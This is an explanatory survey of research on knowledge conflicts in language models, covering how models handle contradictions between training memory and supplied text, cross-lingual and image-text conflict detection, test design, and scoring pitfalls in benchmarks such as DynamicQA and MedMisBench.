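# Knowledge conflicts in language models within a single domain: detecting contradictions and admitting ignorance

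## What a knowledge conflict is, and what "single-domain" means

A knowledge conflict arises when two sources that a language model could use to answer a question support incompatible answers. For example, in late June 2025 a user might ask a model whose training data stops at the end of 2024 which team the baseball player Rafael Devers plays for, and paste in the Boston Red Sox press release *Red Sox Trade Third Baseman/Designated Hitter Rafael Devers to San Francisco Giants* (2025). The model learned in training that Devers plays for Boston, but in the release, dated June 16, Boston announces that it has traded him to San Francisco. The right answer is the Giants, and the model will give that answer only if the newer text overrides what it learned.

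A model's memory, or parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and can state without any text in front of it. The term "parametric" refers to the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The context is the text that comes with the question, such as the press release here, a user's notes, or a batch of search results. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing is in the training data. Coverage differs by subject, so a model can be up to date on one topic and months behind on another. Because retraining is expensive, developers often leave the memory as it is and add newer material through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a company's files, and passes the results to the model as context.

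Retrieval corrects a model's outdated knowledge partly by contradicting it, so some conflict is normal. Other conflicts have worse causes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) lists documents that contain errors and deliberate misinformation, alongside outdated training data. Search results also contradict each other. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

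The word "unambiguous" matters in that figure because an ambiguous question can have more than one correct answer. A search for George Washington's occupation can return both the first American president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907, and both results are correct because they describe different men. Dates can also make correct pages seem to conflict. A page from 2024 that lists Devers at Boston and a page from late June 2025 that lists him at San Francisco were each correct when written, and they conflict only if the question is where he plays now.

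### Three kinds of conflict

Rongwu Xu and colleagues, in a 2024 survey called *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorted conflicts by where the incompatible answers come from:

- *Context-memory conflict*: the context contradicts what the model learned in training. In an example from Liu and Roth, the context has Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, and the model's memory has Andy Jassy.
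- *Inter-context conflict*: two pieces of the context contradict each other. Devers hit a home run for Boston on the Sunday before the trade, as CBS News (2025) reported, so a match report from that day and the press release from the next give two different teams.
- *Intra-memory conflict*: the model's own memory holds incompatible answers, which surface under different wordings or in repeated samples. Asked who runs Amazon Web Services, a model answers Garman; asked to name the company's chief executive, it answers Jassy.

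*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same three categories. It deals with AI agents whose saved memories clash with their written procedures, and it classifies this clash as inter-context conflict. The word "memory" can mislead here, because agent builders often use it to mean notes that a program stores and feeds back later, and such notes are context in the sense used here.

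In practice, the kinds of conflict can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model receives both the Sunday match report and the Monday press release, and answers "Boston". It may have relied on the older document or answered from memory, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Even without documents, an outdated answer doesn't prove that the model never learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined outdated answers from four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in cases where the newer fact was demonstrably in memory too. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of those cases.

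### What a good answer does

In the Devers example, a good answer accepts the correction in the genuine press release. If the release were instead a forgery in which Boston trades him to the Chicago Cubs, a good answer would reject the claim, or at least not repeat it as fact. When two documents contradict each other, a good answer reports the contradiction and settles it if the evidence allows. The conflict between the match report and the press release is easy to settle because the release is later and announces the change. Conflicting crowd estimates are often harder to settle. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o, with access to the web, put a protest outside South Korea's National Assembly at 2,000 people without telling the reader that its news sources gave conflicting numbers. When neither memory nor context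 is enough to answer a question, a good answer says so, which researchers call abstention.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far a model should go beyond reporting a conflict. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model should identify that a conflict exists, pinpoint the disputed information, and give a distinct answer for each side, leaving the choice to the user. Luo and colleagues consider a user who has unknowingly supplied a faulty document, and ask what behaviour would limit the damage. Their ideal answer flags the conflict, corrects the false claim, and shows which statements come from the document and which from the model, so that the reader can check them. If the model refuses the task, they think it should offer an alternative.

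Each proposal suits a different situation. When two crowd estimates have equal standing, the model should show the user both, since nobody has grounds to pick one. If it did the same with the Giants and the Cubs, the user would have to resolve a conflict that the model may be better placed to resolve, and the forgery would look like a legitimate alternative.

The harder difficulty is that accepting corrections and rejecting falsehoods pull against each other. From inside the conversation the genuine release and the forged one look much alike: both contradict memory, and both come in the form of a club announcement. Suppose a model follows the context on a fixed share *p* of such questions, whether or not the text is true, and otherwise keeps to its memory. Suppose also that the memory is outdated wherever the text is a true correction and right wherever the text is false. The model then scores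 *p* on the corrections and 1 − *p* on the falsehoods, and the two scores add up to 1 whatever the value of *p*. A model that follows the context nine times in ten accepts 90% of corrections and rejects 10% of falsehoods. Training it to be more sceptical only moves the failures from one column to the other. A test made up entirely of corrections would put the most gullible model at the top, and a test made up of falsehoods would put the most stubborn one there. (Which way models actually lean is a matter of dispute.)

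To do better on both counts, a model has to follow true texts more often than false ones, so it needs some sign that tells them apart. This could be the text's source, its date, or the mutability of the fact, meaning how likely it is to change over time. For example, a player's team can change but his birthplace can't. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) found that models produce reasoning about change over time for facts that have changed, and almost never for stable ones, but that their final answers rarely reflect this distinction.

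### One medium, one language, one subject

A conflict is single-domain when all its sources share a medium, a language and a subject. The medium here is text. The example of Devers and an English press release is single-domain, but adding a photograph of him in a Boston uniform or an article in Spanish would make it mixed. Wang and colleagues use "domain" for twenty fields of knowledge, from mathematics to music, while others use it for a medium or a language. The definition fits documents better than a model's memory, which comes from text in many languages. For a context-memory conflict, one can require only that the question, the supplied text and the answer from memory share a language and a subject.

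Many tests are single-domain in this sense but don't use the term. For example, *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) covers only English text and lists images, other languages and agents with tools as outside its scope. The cleanest evidence on whether this limit makes a test easier comes from an experiment that Wu and colleagues ran at Carnegie Mellon University and published in October 2025.

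They gave a model two pieces of evidence that supported contradictory answers to one question, and varied only whether the two pieces were of the same kind. For the language test, they used GPT-4o to generate material on 400 topics. Each topic had an English news paragraph about a fictitious event, a question, and a Chinese paragraph that contradicted the English one on the answer. In one pair, a new gene-editing technique raises crop yields by about 25% according to the English paragraph and about 15% according to the Chinese one. Because the events never happened, no model could answer from memory, which removes the uncertainty present with the two Devers documents. They then used translation to make an all-English pair and an all-Chinese pair from each mixed pair, with the same contradiction. The question stayed in English.

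The media test used 500 photographs with questions from an existing collection. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that contradicted it and one that agreed with it, and the image generator DALL-E 3 made a picture to match the contradicting description. This produced conflicts between two texts, between two images, and between a text and an image. The test uses no invented news, but memory is again of little use because the answer depends on the particular scene.

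The measure was the conflict detection rate, the share of responses from which a reader can tell that the pieces of evidence contradict each other. GPT-4o marked each response 1 or 0. A response that names both 25% and 15% as competing figures scores 1, and a confident "25%" scores 0. The measure gives no credit for resolving a conflict, since the model would have no basis for choosing between two invented reports. The standard prompt asked the model to answer the question without hinting that anything was wrong.

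Models recognised the conflict up to 90% of the time within a single medium, but as little as 3% of the time across media. These figures are the extremes of the range rather than one model's scores, and Wu and colleagues put the largest drop at 65%. The gap was similar when the paragraphs were in different languages. Models detected conflicts about equally often in all-English and all-Chinese pairs, and up to five times as often as in English-Chinese pairs. Results for Turkish and Icelandic were similar to those for Chinese. Detection rates rose when models were explicitly told to report conflicts or asked whether the paragraphs would lead to the same answer, but the gap remained.

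The models' difficulty came from mixing languages or media. They scored equally on all-English and all-Chinese pairs, which they would not have done if they had simply been bad at Chinese. They also detected conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts. Wu and colleagues traced the difficulty with mixed pairs to attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the context contributes to the next word of the answer. English text contributed more than Chinese, and text contributed more than images. Raising the weight of the source that contributed less improved detection by up to 43 percentage points across languages and by 18 across media.

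Ordinary training on both kinds of material did not fix the imbalance. Aya-23, a model built to be multilingual, did no better than the others on mixed pairs, and further training on both English and Chinese examples helped little. Training worked better when each example combined an English and a Chinese instruction and required a reply to both. This raised detection across languages by 37%, and the equivalent method for text and images doubled detection between the two, even though the training data contained no contradictions.

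GPT-4o wrote the test material, judged the responses and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favor. However, a lenient judge would probably have raised the scores for matched and mixed pairs alike, and the relevant measure is the gap between them. The models are also dated. The main comparison covered GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Aya-23, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, all from 2024.

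The 3% figure is out of date for the strongest models released since then. In *CLASH* (2025), a different test of contradictions between images and text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised about 92% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 81%. Smaller models did worse, with GPT-4.1 Mini recognising 40% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 21%. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which uses misleading text to distort a model's judgement of where a scene is, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the conflict in only 14.2% of cases.

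The language gap has lasted longer. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, a pair of Wikipedia articles in two languages and varied only the language of the question. It kept only facts from after each model's cutoff that the model also got wrong without the articles. When the English article lacked a fact, the models generally found it in the other article. When the two articles conflicted, the models strongly favored the one in the language of the question, so a Korean and an American asking the same thing in their own languages would come away with different facts. The experiment measured which article the models followed, not how well they detected the conflict.

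Single-domain conflicts are therefore the easier case, which makes them useful for diagnosing why a model fails. If a model reads two English paragraphs that give different yields for the same crop trial and reports only one, the failure cannot be due to poor Chinese, poor handling of images, or an imbalance between kinds of input. One possible cause is the order of the passages. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, models tended to rely on whichever passage came first, even within a single medium, and shifting attention towards the later passage improved detection.

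The easier case is not solved, either. In November 2026 Luo and colleagues reported on five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The models answered multiple-choice questions alongside a document that supported a wrong option. The test used only questions that every model had reliably answered correctly without the document. Everything was text, yet only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Much older models reached 90% in the Carnegie Mellon work because the kind of conflict was different, with both halves of the contradiction in the prompt. In Luo's test one half was in the model's memory, and a model that answers straight from the document never compares the two.

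## How to test a model: the same question with and without the conflicting text

Luo and colleagues tested the models' knowledge before showing them a document. This matters because a model that repeats a document's claim gives the same answer whether it previously had a correct belief or no belief at all. To test for context-memory conflict, researchers therefore ask each question twice, once closed-book (with no supporting text) and once open-book (with the conflicting text in the prompt).

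### Step 1: find out what the model believes

A single closed-book answer can mislead, because models normally choose each word partly at random and may answer differently on another try. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. Testers therefore sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same thing, and treat the most common answer as the model's belief.

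TRACK, the benchmark introduced in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tests whether a model knows a fact by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt for factual questions tells the model to make an educated guess and always name something. Another model, GPT-5-mini, compares each answer with the true one, and a fact counts as known if the correct answer is the most frequent. The model's confidence is the share of the ten answers that are correct. In eight models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT families, tested for a January 2026 paper, confidence clustered near 1 for known facts and near 0 for unknown ones, so ten samples left few borderline cases.

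TRACK also interprets the scores near 0 to mean that models are aware of what they don't know. This doesn't follow, because a model told to guess can't show such awareness, and it also scores 0 if it gives the same outdated answer ten times. The difference matters for a conflict test because a model that answers "Boston" ten times has a belief that the Devers press release can contradict, while a model that names ten different teams doesn't.

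TRACK's rule can also misidentify a model's belief, because it groups correct answers by meaning but wrong ones only by identical text. Suppose four of ten answers are "San Francisco Giants", which is correct, three are "Boston Red Sox" and three are "Red Sox". The correct answer forms the largest group, so the fact counts as known, although the model named Boston six times. TRACK asks for a bare name, which reduces such variation, and it only has to find the facts that a model lacks. A test that has to identify the wrong belief itself must group all answers by meaning.

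### Semantic entropy: how divided the memory is

The same groups can show whether the model's memory holds competing answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure for this called semantic entropy:

SE(*x*) = − Σ p(*c* | *x*) log p(*c* | *x*)

*x* is the question, *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers in that group. The sum runs over the groups, and the logarithm is natural. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other when read together with the question. A small language model trained to recognise implication makes these comparisons. When the researchers checked its judgements by hand, it was right about 93% of the time on one collection of questions and 96% on another.

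In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model is now nearly sure the answer is Paris. Semantic entropy counts the two Paris answers as one answer with a probability of 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.33.

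Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) showed that using the share of samples in each group instead works about as well. Suppose a tester asks ten times who runs Amazon Web Services. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are "Andy Jassy", 0.67 if six name Jassy and four name Matt Garman, and 2.30 if each answer names a different person.

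*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using semantic entropy to estimate intra-memory conflict, because sampling at a high temperature draws out answers that a model would otherwise rarely give. A tester can't identify a conflict from the entropy alone, and also has to look at the groups of answers. Eight answers for Jassy and one each for two other people give an entropy of 0.64, almost the same as the six-to-four split, but this looks more like one firm belief with some noise.

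Low entropy can also be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the measure does not detect errors that a model learned in training and repeats consistently. It also misses conflicts that depend on wording. If a model always gives one answer to one phrasing and a different answer to another, the entropy for each phrasing is 0, and the conflict appears only when the tester pools the samples from both. Grouping errors can make entropy too high. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so a model that was sure of the date looked uncertain.

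It is unclear how well semantic entropy detects real intra-memory conflicts. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran the DynamicQA experiments on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2. Like the original study, they did not find higher semantic entropy for facts that change, even though the training data contain both old and new versions of those facts. The dataset's design may partly explain this result, because it uses the number of Wikipedia edits to identify facts that change, and many edits are only corrections.

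### Step 2: add the conflicting text and ask again

The open-book run repeats the question with the conflicting text in the prompt. Some tests use real text, such as news from after the knowledge cutoff, but many use text made for the test. For *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917.

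Such edits can damage a passage. In a sample the researchers graded, 84% of the edited passages were grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. They also ran a version of the test without a conflict, replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Their model, built on Google's T5, still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Without this control, a tester might have blamed all such answers on the conflict.

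Text written by a language model reads more smoothly, but it may change which answer is correct. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write misleading claims for 10,932 medical questions, and asked a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers to review a sample. In 84.3% of the reviews, reviewers judged that the original answer was still correct after the new claim. In the rest, a model that changed its answer may not have made a mistake.

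The two runs should word the question identically and differ only in the conflicting text. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) put statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about the capital. Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when asked a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A tester who also changed the format between the two runs could not tell whether the format or the conflicting text had changed the answer.

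The length of the prompt can matter too. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage on plant biology between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. The same passage reduced false answers from a small Ministral model by 39 percentage points. A third run, with an irrelevant text as long as the conflicting one, therefore helps show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

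### Step 3: sort the answers

A response to the forged Devers release can fall into one of five categories:

- *Memory's answer*: he plays for Boston.
- *The context's answer*: he plays for the Cubs.
- *Neither*: he plays for the New York Yankees.
- *Conflict reported*: the release contradicts what the model learned.
- *Abstained*: the model declines to name a team.

These categories can overlap, since a response can report the conflict and still settle on Boston. It is better to record separately which answer the response endorses, if any, and whether it mentions the conflict. Many tests record only the endorsed answer. Longpre and colleagues sorted answers into original, substitute and other, so a response that described the conflict would have counted as "other". Multiple-choice tests have no option for such a response unless the tester adds one.

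Some responses neither repeat the answer the model gave without the conflicting text nor adopt the text's answer, and this group can be large. Dey and colleagues found that, on stable facts, Llama 2 kept its original answer in 3.6% of responses and switched to the text's answer in 72.5%, which leaves almost a quarter in neither group.

### The measures and a worked example

Four measures summarise the sorted answers. The context-following rate is the share of conflict questions on which the model gives the context's answer. The memorisation ratio, from Longpre and colleagues, compares only the two competing answers:

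*M* = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A ratio of 1 means that whenever the model gave one of the two answers, it gave the original, and 0 means that it always gave the substitute. The ratio excludes all other responses, so it can stay the same even when the model mostly fails to give either answer. It is 0.5 for a model that gives each answer 500 times, and also for one that gives each answer 100 times and something else 800 times.

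The attack success rate, which is meant for false texts, is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong once the misleading text is added. The targeted version counts only answers that change to the specific falsehood the tester planted. Zhou and colleagues use the gap between the two rates to distinguish a model directly adopting the false claim from a more general loss of stability.

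For an invented example, take 1,000 questions, of which a model answers 700 correctly closed-book. The tester then adds a false passage to each question, with these results:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 340 | 360 (310 of them the planted answer) | 700 |
| Wrong closed-book | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 38%. The attack success rate is 360/700, or 51.4%, and the targeted rate is 310/700, or 44.3%. If the tester counts only the 700 known questions as conflicts, the context-following rate is also 44.3%. The memorisation ratio on those questions is 340/(340 + 310), or 52.3%.

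The 32-point fall in accuracy suggests that the passages spoiled about a third of the answers, but they in fact spoiled more than half of those that could be spoiled. One reason is that accuracy is a share of all 1,000 questions, including the 300 that the model had wrong from the start. The other is that 40 new correct answers cancel out 40 of the losses. If *a* is the closed-book accuracy, *s* the attack success rate and *g* the share of wrong answers that turn right, then

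fall in accuracy = *a* × *s* − (1 − *a*) × *g*

Here the result is 0.70 × 0.514 − 0.30 × 0.133, or 0.32. The second term covers wrong answers that turn right, either by chance on a second try or because the added text contains a useful hint, so it doesn't measure whether the model can hold on to what it knows. Chance also turns some right answers wrong, which inflates the attack success rate. A second closed-book run would show how many answers change by chance.

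Gains and losses can almost cancel out in the average accuracy. In one part of MedMisBench, each prompt contained a true statement supporting the correct option and a false one supporting each wrong option. Across eleven model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%. But 18.7% of the previously correct answers became wrong, which is about 13 in every 100 questions, so nearly as many must have changed from wrong to right. On the subset drawn from MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, although about a quarter of the previously correct answers became wrong.

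A high score on any of these measures can be good or bad, depending on the purpose of the test. Longpre and colleagues were testing whether systems read their documents, so they wanted the model to follow the passage, even when it described the United States fighting Taiwan. Zhou and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a failure.

### How scoring goes wrong

#### Matching words instead of meanings

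The simplest scoring programs compare strings of characters. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. When they read a sample of the responses scored as "other", they found "the astros" where the original answer was "the Houston Astros", and "Amsterdam" where the substitute was "New Amsterdam". In the main experiment, a fifth of the sampled "other" responses should have been counted as one of the two competing answers. The share was 40% in the version that only replaced a name with another name for the same thing. A large "other" category is therefore a reason to read some of the responses in it.

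Looser rules cause different errors. DynamicQA accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words it shares with the reference in the same order, is above 0.3. If the reference answer for the screenwriter of *The Shining* is "Stanley Kubrick", the wrong answer "Stanley Donen" gets 0.5 on the usual version of the score and passes. A correct fifteen-word sentence that includes Kubrick's full name gets 0.24 and fails, because the other thirteen words lower its score.

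Comparing two scoring methods can reveal what one of them misses. Fouilhé and colleagues searched the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response for the two competing names, and separately checked which name the model gave a higher probability. The correlation between the two methods was about 0.98 for how often models answered from memory, but only 0.73 for how often they followed the context, mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the probability method cannot detect. The ten-token search can also miss the answers of reasoning models, which may still be working towards an answer at that point.

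#### Mistaking ignorance for trust

A model that has never learned a fact will often repeat whatever the context claims, and a test that doesn't also ask the question without the context will mistake this for trust in the context. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, small models hardly ever kept to memory when the prompt named a false author for a book. But without that prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had not named a single author correctly, so they had no knowledge for the false name to contradict. For national capitals, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more were right at least 85% of the time without the conflicting text, so a false capital usually did contradict something they knew.

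The same problem affects comparisons between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models kept to their memorized answers more often, but closed-book recall also rose with size. The trend may be at least partly due to larger models having more memorized answers to keep to.

Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, but did not test whether it could answer them closed-book. A model can answer correctly just by reading the passage, so some of their low memorisation ratios may occur because the model never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for questions with a ratio below 0.2. Counting only facts that the model gets right closed-book removes most of the doubt.

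#### A bug in the scoring code

Dey and colleagues reran DynamicQA to find out why its conclusions about changing facts differ from those of another benchmark, MULAN, and discovered an error in DynamicQA's published code. With context, DynamicQA runs each question twice, once with the original passage and once with an edited one. It compares the first response with the original answer and the second with the substitute, then averages the two results. Without context (the closed-book test), only the original answer is correct, but the code still applied the same average. Half of the closed-book score therefore depended on whether the model happened to produce a substitute that was not in the prompt.

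Once Dey and colleagues fixed this, closed-book accuracy rose by between 67% and 84% in relative terms. For Llama 2 on stable facts, it went from about 13% to 23%. It did not double, presumably because a few closed-book answers had matched the substitute by chance or through the loose matching rule. Accuracy with context stayed within 1% of the published values. The bug had therefore understated the models' closed-book accuracy and overstated how much the passages helped, although the main conclusions of DynamicQA still held after the correction. The original team could have caught the bug by running the scoring program on perfect closed-book answers, which would have scored only about 50%.

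#### Automatic judges

A response can report a conflict in too many ways for a list of strings to cover, so researchers often have a language model judge the responses. They check the judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with people's. TRACK used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether its test items were factually correct, and the two models' verdicts matched a doctoral student's with an average F1 score of 98%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.) This result is encouraging, but it concerns the quality of the test items, not the grading of answers. Because there was only one human annotator, it also doesn't show how much two people would have disagreed.

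Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, did make that comparison. Two people and GPT-5 rated how evenly 108 responses used conflicting pieces of evidence. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the two people, 0.55 between GPT-5 and one of them, and 0.56 between GPT-5 and the other.

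On this task, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and the small difference in its favor means little with only 108 responses. But a kappa of 0.52 is not high. If the ratings were yes or no and split evenly, it would mean that two people gave the same verdict 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A better judge would not solve this, because people disagree about what counts as even use of the evidence. Grading whether a response names Boston or the Cubs is much easier, and a kappa near 0.5 there would be a sign of a problem with the judge or its instructions.

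## Why some tests find models stubborn and others find them credulous

The first large tests of context-memory conflict had opposite results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models often ignored a passage in which one name had been swapped for another. A model they trained on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, which consists of questions about news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a false answer. When ChatGPT then answered the question given only that passage, its memorisation ratio was 3.7%, meaning it followed the passage about 96% of the time.

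If models usually keep their trained answers when a retrieved document contradicts them, retrieval will often fail to correct an outdated model. If they usually adopt the answer in the retrieved document, anyone who gets a false page into the search results can change the answer.

### The clues in a swapped passage

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the test passages are written. In one of their examples, swapping the city's name produced "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." The monument is still a clue to the original answer, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. when asked for the capital. A fluent passage written to support the false answer has no such clue, because the writer invents details to fit. To support the claim that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania, ChatGPT wrote that a government website lists it as the capital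 and that the royal palace is there.

Random swaps can also produce nonsense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, where the swapped-in answer was "Heartbreak Hotel". In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues deliberately created nonsense by replacing a number or date with a name, and their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. A model that rejects such a passage might still accept a believable false one.

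Several later results fit this explanation. Xie and colleagues gave models both kinds of passage, with the same instruction to answer from the evidence, and the models kept to memory far more often when the passage was a swapped one. In *CONFLICTBANK* (2024), Su, Zhang and colleagues gave fluent false passages to twelve open-weight models, and all of them followed the passage more often than their memory. Models also tend to follow real documents. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added an unedited passage with the right answer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. However, the models may have held these wrong answers less firmly than the facts in the other tests.

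The missing clues may not be why the fluent passages work, because a rewrite changes other things too. It usually repeats the claim, and repetition alone has a large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition on models from the Pythia family, using their false sentences about capitals. With one copy of the sentence, the 2.8-billion-parameter model favored the false capital 29% of the time. With two identical copies, every model in the family favored it 85–97% of the time, although the second copy adds no evidence.

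A rewrite also adds supporting detail. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage supporting its own answer and another supporting a false one, and it chose the false answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the false passage down to the bare answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Authorship may matter as well. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that models rely more on machine-written passages than on retrieved ones, even when neither agrees with their memory.

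### How the 2021 models were trained

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested GPT-3 on passages made by Longpre's swapping method, which allows a direct check on the explanation. GPT-3 gave the swapped-in name 85.4% of the time and the original 4.5% of the time on Natural Questions facts it had answered correctly closed-book. Longpre's T5 model gave the swapped-in name 33% of the time, the original 20%, and neither 47%. The memorisation ratio is about 5% for GPT-3 and 38% for T5, so leftover clues don't always make a model stubborn.

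Part of the difference probably comes from training. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on questions that each came with one retrieved passage, which did not always contain the answer. A model that has to produce the right answer even when the passage lacks it learns to rely on memory. The less relevant the training passages were, the more often T5 ignored altered passages in later tests. The answers it kept to also came mostly from this training. Its memorisation ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, compared with 1.5% on questions with new answers.

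The prompt also showed GPT-3 what the testers wanted, through sixteen worked examples in which the correct response was the swapped-in name. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) found that such examples, together with a reworded prompt, lowered GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio on swapped passages by 32.2% compared with a plain prompt. But the examples can't fully explain GPT-3's result, since an earlier version, Text-Davinci-001, gave the swapped-in name only 57.9% of the time.

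### One false sentence, with and without a prior answer

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata proposes that the contradictory findings come from three different situations. On this account, the quality of the text matters most when a model sees a single document, and how well the model knows the fact matters most when its own answer is also in the prompt. Instructions that name the source to use outweigh both.

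The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each came with one sentence asserting a false answer of the right type. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the prompt first reminded the model of its closed-book answer. In a third, that answer appeared as the model's earlier turn in a conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence. In a separate run on 100 questions, the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

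| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | Own answer in an earlier turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

In the first column, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost always followed the false sentence even when they had known the correct answer. Claude had answered 52% of the questions correctly without the sentence, but it failed to follow the sentence on only 0.9% of them. Even if it had known the answer to every question in that 0.9%, it would still have abandoned at least 98% of its correct answers. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at least 97%. The last column shows that the models could still use what they knew. Claude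 and GPT-5.5 rarely repeated the false sentence when told not to rely on it, even though it was still present. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time.

Models were less likely to accept false sentences about well-known facts, at least once they had committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata split the questions into thirds by the number of Wikipedia page views for their subjects. In the conversation test, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of the most obscure third and 71.7% of the best-known third. For Llama, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's rate hardly varied. The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results table lists that figure for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones. When Claude was given the false sentence alone, popularity made almost no difference, as expected given that it followed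 nearly every sentence.

The drop after a prior answer is hard to interpret. Jeripity Venkata attributes it to the structure of the conversation, but the wording changed too. In the conversation test, the user introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees," which alerts the model to the conflict, while the one-turn reminder only quotes the model's old answer. About a quarter of DeepSeek's responses gave neither answer, so its low rate partly reflects hedging.

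Xie and colleagues had seen a similar shift when they added the model's remembered answer to the prompt as a second passage. ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0%. They describe the general pattern as a strong confirmation bias, but 43.0% is below the 50% expected of an unbiased model choosing between two equally good passages. Some other models did favour memory, with ratios of 52–65%.

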